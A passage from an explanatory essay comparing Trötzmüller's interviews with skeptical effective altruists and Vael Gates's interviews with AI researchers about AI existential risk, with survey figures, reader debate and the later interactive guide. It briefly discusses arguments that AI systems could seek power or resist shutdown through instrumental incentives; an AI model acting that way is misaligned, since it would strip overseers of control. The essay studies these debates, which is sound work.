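Another interviewee had asked why, if the risk was so great, nobody was talking about a total ban on AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This proposal is much weaker than a ban, but people inside the industry are now publicly discussing how to slow down.

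None of these events shows that AI could cause human extinction. One interviewee would have to see a rogue AI destroy a city before believing it was as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal, and hacking a website is far less destructive. Others argued that intelligence has limited power because the world is too chaotic to predict, much as the weather is more than a few days ahead.

Researchers are divided on related questions. Grace and colleagues asked participants about the argument that if AI systems did most research, technological progress could become over ten times faster within five years. The median participant gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct. The survey also asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median answer fell below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to attain power.

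It is also still unclear how much safety work helps. An interviewee with experience in development work had learned to expect nice-sounding ideas without empirical backing to fail, and often to make things worse. By 2023, tlevin had also grown less hopeful about alignment research. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were more hopeful about mitigation in general. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual, but only five of them if people took pragmatic measures. These were estimates, not measured effects, and a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

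How to divide resources depends on both of these questions and on values. One interviewee wanted to put nuclear and biological weapons first because they thought AGI was more than 50 years away, an argument that is much weaker now that forecasts have shortened. Another had seen people offer thousands of dollars in prizes for imagining future worlds with AI, and thought of how many children the money could save. Faster AI progress doesn't answer that objection, which also depends on whether the prizes reduce the risk and how much a small reduction is worth compared with a child's life now.

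## How does the post compare with Vael Gates's interviews, and what came of the two projects?

In February and March 2022, a few months before Trötzmüller published his post, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five were recommended to Gates as people worth hearing on safety, and were generally more senior.

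Gates recruited by cold email and paid the participants. The email asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety, so it was less likely than Trötzmüller's invitation to put off people who find that subject tedious. Still, Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and thought the sample skewed towards sociable people who had time or wanted the money. An archived project page, *Interviews*, describes the 92 as "randomly selected", but with so few replies they are not a random sample of researchers.

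In May, Gates (2022) released 11 transcripts in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* and wrote that the other 86 would stay private. In late July, Gates emailed the 86 interviewees to ask whether they would agree to publication. Of the 82 who replied, 72 agreed, and by 1 February 2023 the public collection had grown to 83 anonymized transcripts.

| | Gates | Trötzmüller |
|---|---|---|
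| People interviewed | 97 AI researchers, whatever their views on risk | 22 EAs who doubted the risk or thought AI safety overrated |
| Recruitment | Cold emails offering payment | Invitations in EA's online channels |
| Interviewer's role | Presented arguments for concern and discussed the replies | Drew out people's views, with an occasional counterargument |
| Output | 83 transcripts, a talk and a quantitative report | One post of quotations sorted by argument |
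| Counting of answers | Yes, by tagging the transcripts | No |
| Follow-up | Email after five to six months | None reported |

### What the researchers told Gates

Gates could count how many people accepted or rejected an argument. Trötzmüller couldn't have produced such figures even if he had counted, because he selected interviewees for their skepticism.

At some point in their interviews, 75% of the researchers said humanity would eventually build AGI, a term Gates used loosely for very capable general systems. Another 22% said only that it never would. Of those who expected AGI, 32% thought it would arrive within 50 years and 40% thought it would take 50 to 200 years, though some gave more than one answer. Opinions also shifted during the interviews. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four cases the analysts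 checked, the estimate came after the denial.

Gates then gave the researchers two arguments that highly intelligent systems are dangerous, one based on the alignment problem and the other on instrumental incentives. For each argument, 55 people called it valid at some point, including any who also rejected it. Of the 95 people who answered the question about the alignment argument, 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it.

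Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the transcripts, cautioned that Gates had not asked everyone every question. This matters most for the question of whether people would work on alignment. Thirteen of the 55 who answered it were potentially interested, but Gates had tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen, to avoid frustrating them. The true share of interested researchers may therefore be lower. One person also did most of the tagging, which was not blinded, and nobody checked all of it.

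Of the 82 people who replied to Gates's follow-up email, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% reported new action at work. The lasting effect was more common among people who had not accepted the alignment argument (about 60%) than among those who had (45%). Shermohammed and Gates interpreted this cautiously, as a sign that even unconvinced people had found the discussion interesting, though Gates may have made those people more worried.

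Interest in alignment research did not predict action either. None of the 13 potentially interested researchers reported doing anything new at work. The 12 researchers who did had all either said they would not work on alignment or not answered that question. These groups are too small to conclude much from, but they are a reason not to treat polite interest in an interview as a commitment.

### Where the two groups agreed

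The researchers most often rejected the argument about instrumental incentives because they thought that nobody would design an AI's objective in a way that created the problem, or that people or other AI systems would oversee the AI. Trötzmüller's interviewees made both points. One EA gave a more technical version of the first, arguing that shutdown can't enter a model's objective unless developers penalise it.

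Both groups also noticed that humans have conflicting goals, but drew different conclusions. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed reasoned that people are misaligned with each other too, so misaligned AI might be no worse. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees concluded that nobody could align an AI with human goals, because those goals keep changing.

Many people in both groups thought that somebody capable was already dealing with the danger. The researchers trusted society, governments and the leading AI companies to keep things under control, while the EAs who believed in an "A-Team" trusted the AI safety researchers they had met. Shermohammed and Gates suggested telling researchers how small and poorly funded the safety community is compared with the companies building AI, but that wouldn't have answered the A-Team objection, which rests on how good the safety researchers are.

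Complaints about status, echo chambers and Yudkowsky are prominent only in Trötzmüller's interviews, probably because the two interviewers asked different questions of different people. Trötzmüller asked whether EA overrates AI safety, which invites criticism of EA, while Gates's main questions were about AI. Of the researchers Gates interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, so most didn't know enough to complain about the people who work on alignment.

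Gates's results bear on the echo chamber complaint, however, because they come from people outside the movement. Of the people in Gates's sample who had never heard of AI alignment, 30, or slightly more than half, called the argument for it valid. Gates had just explained the argument to them, so they had not thought of it independently, and some may have been agreeing with a friendly interviewer. But people can evidently find the argument valid without having spent years reading Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

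### How readers received the transcripts

Gates's May post received 170 points on LessWrong, and most of the comments on the EA Forum version were thanks. One commenter worried that AI safety had become insular, because people in the field assumed that AI researchers hadn't thought much about AGI, but many of the researchers in the transcripts knew the arguments well. Gates replied that this was not true of most interviewees. In the large conference sample, most people had thought little about the future more than 50 years ahead and had not heard of AI alignment. Five of the 11 researchers in the release the commenter had been reading were included because their opinions about safety seemed especially useful.

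The same commenter asked for a list of the researchers' common arguments for worrying less, with counterarguments and replies to those. Trötzmüller's catalogue two months later came close to this, but it listed EAs' arguments and had few counterarguments. Gates planned to provide something similar, but warned that the conference authors' arguments were generally less carefully thought through than those of the five recommended experts.

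On LessWrong, a few readers also argued with the interviewees in detail, which hardly anyone did under Trötzmüller's post. One researcher had dismissed fears about GPT-3 because it switches between so many "personalities" that it could hardly carry out a plan. A reader liked the passage but expected developers to make later systems more coherent in order to make them more capable. Another thought the researcher was mostly wrong about how hard consistency is to achieve. These readers had full transcripts and could dispute a whole chain of reasoning, whereas Trötzmüller's quotations are often only a sentence or two long.

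### Should skeptics get a library of answers?

Marshall, who had enjoyed the post, doubted that Skeptical Science was the right model for the library Trötzmüller wanted to build. That site exists largely to rebut misinformation, which is appropriate because climate scientists essentially agree that humans are causing climate change. Marshall asked whether experts agreed as much about existential risk from AI, and whether anyone had thoroughly debunked the strongest skeptical arguments. If not, Marshall thought more foundational work like the interviews should come first.

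Eli Rose answered that there was no such consensus. AI risk isn't a field of study in the way climate science is, so it's unclear who the experts are. Rose thought technical AI researchers might be the best choice but not a good one, because their job is to make progress on particular problems, not to forecast where the whole field is going or what will follow. Gates had told the commenter in May that most of the conference authors had given little thought to the distant future, which supports Rose's point.

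Marshall agreed, and didn't expect much consensus even once the field matured. Scientists can check models of the climate or an asteroid's path against history, which leaves less to dispute. Marshall concluded that educating skeptics suits a mature field with strong consensus, while a young field benefits from engaging with them constructively.

Rose's point also weakens an argument on each side. The skeptic who was reassured by how few AI researchers are alarmed was treating them as authorities on a question most of them don't study. Anyone who cites surveys of these researchers to show the danger is real has the same problem.

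Marshall's objection is stronger against the purpose of Skeptical Science than against its format. Contributors to a library can explain an argument at three levels of difficulty and still say that it is unsettled. They can also correct plain factual errors, which Trötzmüller had warned the catalogue might contain, without waiting for a consensus on extinction.

As an alternative, Marshall suggested that prominent skeptics and proponents debate their best arguments in plain language, live or in writing, and Chris Leong liked the idea. Raphaël S planned to map the arguments on Kialo, and Marcel D, who had suggested similar uses of the site for some time, supported the plan. Nobody posted a finished map in the thread.

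Marcel D also wanted research on how quickly a conversation can move from explaining AI risk to convincing someone of it, whether expert statements persuade people better than theoretical arguments, and whether fiction increases people's fears or makes them easier to dismiss. Marcel D found it hard in conversation to avoid both sounding obsessed and understating the danger. Gates's interviews offer a little evidence on persuasion. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said they had changed their minds about something during the interview. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, which inflates the share.

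### The interactive guide

In *AI Safety Arguments*, Trötzmüller (2023) announced an interactive guide that he had written with guidance and some additional text from Gates. The guide was part of a new website that also held the transcripts and Shermohammed's report. The launch post, *"AI Risk Discussions" website*, expressed the hope that people would forward the site to technical AI researchers.

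The guide has five chapters, on when generally capable AI might arrive, the alignment problem, instrumental incentives, how AI might be dangerous, and working on safety. A chapter opens with an argument, and readers say whether they agree. Those who disagree can choose from several objections, each linked to a short article with possible counterarguments. After reading an article, they say whether they find it plausible and return to the start of the chapter. They can skip to the next chapter at any time. The chapter on how AI might be dangerous is a short interlude without counterarguments.

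Readers can comment on individual pages, and at the end they see how their answers compare with the average visitor's. Trötzmüller wrote the whole guide in a Google Doc, which software converts into the website. He offered the system to anyone who wanted to explain another EA cause, such as biosecurity.

The guide resembles the library Trötzmüller had proposed, but it leaves out much of what his interviewees said. Most of its objections and counterarguments come directly from Gates's interviews, and it was intended for AI researchers. No chapter discusses whether EA overrates AI safety, the subject of almost half of Trötzmüller's catalogue. Someone who accepts the risk but distrusts the movement, or would rather fund global health, would agree with most of the guide but find few answers to their objections.

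The guide's EA Forum announcement received 32 karma and five comments, compared with 293 karma and 31 comments for the interviews. Two of the five comments were Gates's replies to a reader who had been unable to post a comment in the guide, and another said only "Congrats!" Only PeterSlattery discussed the guide as a whole. He found it helpful and more engaging than other presentations of the arguments, but asked who would use it and for what. He suggested uses such as training newcomers to AI safety and running a yearly panel of about 100 safety researchers to track how their answers changed. He also wanted the site to show how many people had completed the guide. Without that number, it is hard to judge from the karma how many people used it.

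Trötzmüller and Gates also had doubts. Gates liked the clear, comprehensive content, but Trötzmüller thought parts of the argumentation needed more rigor. Both liked the interactive format but weren't sure it was the best way to talk to people. Readers pick from a limited set of objections and then get a lot of text trying to counter their choice. Both authors wondered whether this would create resistance, and whether the harm might outweigh the benefit.

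This is close to Marshall's worry about educating people when one should be engaging with them. The guide was meant to replicate Gates's interviews, not necessarily to convince, but readers can't get an answer to an objection it doesn't list. When releasing the first transcripts, Gates had compared interviewing to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are, regardless of how persuasive the arguments are. If that's right, the guide kept the interviews' arguments but lost the relationship that had helped make them work.

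### After the launch

The guide lost its funder on the day it was released. The AI Safety Field Building Hub, which Gates started in July 2022, paid for the guide with money from the FTX Future Fund. Updates to *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* record that Gates stopped hiring on 12 November 2022, a day after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, and that the hub ended on 1 February 2023. According to *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, further work depended on new funding.

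Gates went on to found Arkose, a nonprofit that helped machine learning researchers get involved in AI safety. Arkose again used one-on-one conversations, holding calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Only about half gave feedback, and 78% of those said the first call had accelerated their involvement. Arkose then closed because it couldn't find funding.

Arkose expected its lists of papers, jobs and researchers to stay online but be updated less often. The archived copy of *Interviews* lists the guide beside the transcripts and the report, but that doesn't show that the guide still works or that anyone maintains it. Gates has also moved on, first to lead content at the research nonprofit FAR.AI and then at Humans in Control, according to *Vael Gates*, a profile on FAR.AI's site.

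Other researchers have found the transcripts useful. Field drew on them for the survey of experts, which wouldn't have been possible with Trötzmüller's rearranged quotations. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a study based on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, names Gates's project among similar earlier work and describes its own approach as more qualitative.

aisafety.info, the website of a question-and-answer project called Stampy, is now probably the closest thing to Trötzmüller's library. Its contents page, *aisafety.info, the Table of Content*, has a "Not convinced?" section. Several of its questions could have come from his interviews, such as whether humans would win by force of numbers, whether a superintelligence would be wise, and why people can't just turn the AI off. Trötzmüller and Gates had given the Stampy team permission to reuse their material, though it is unclear from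 the list of questions whether the team did.
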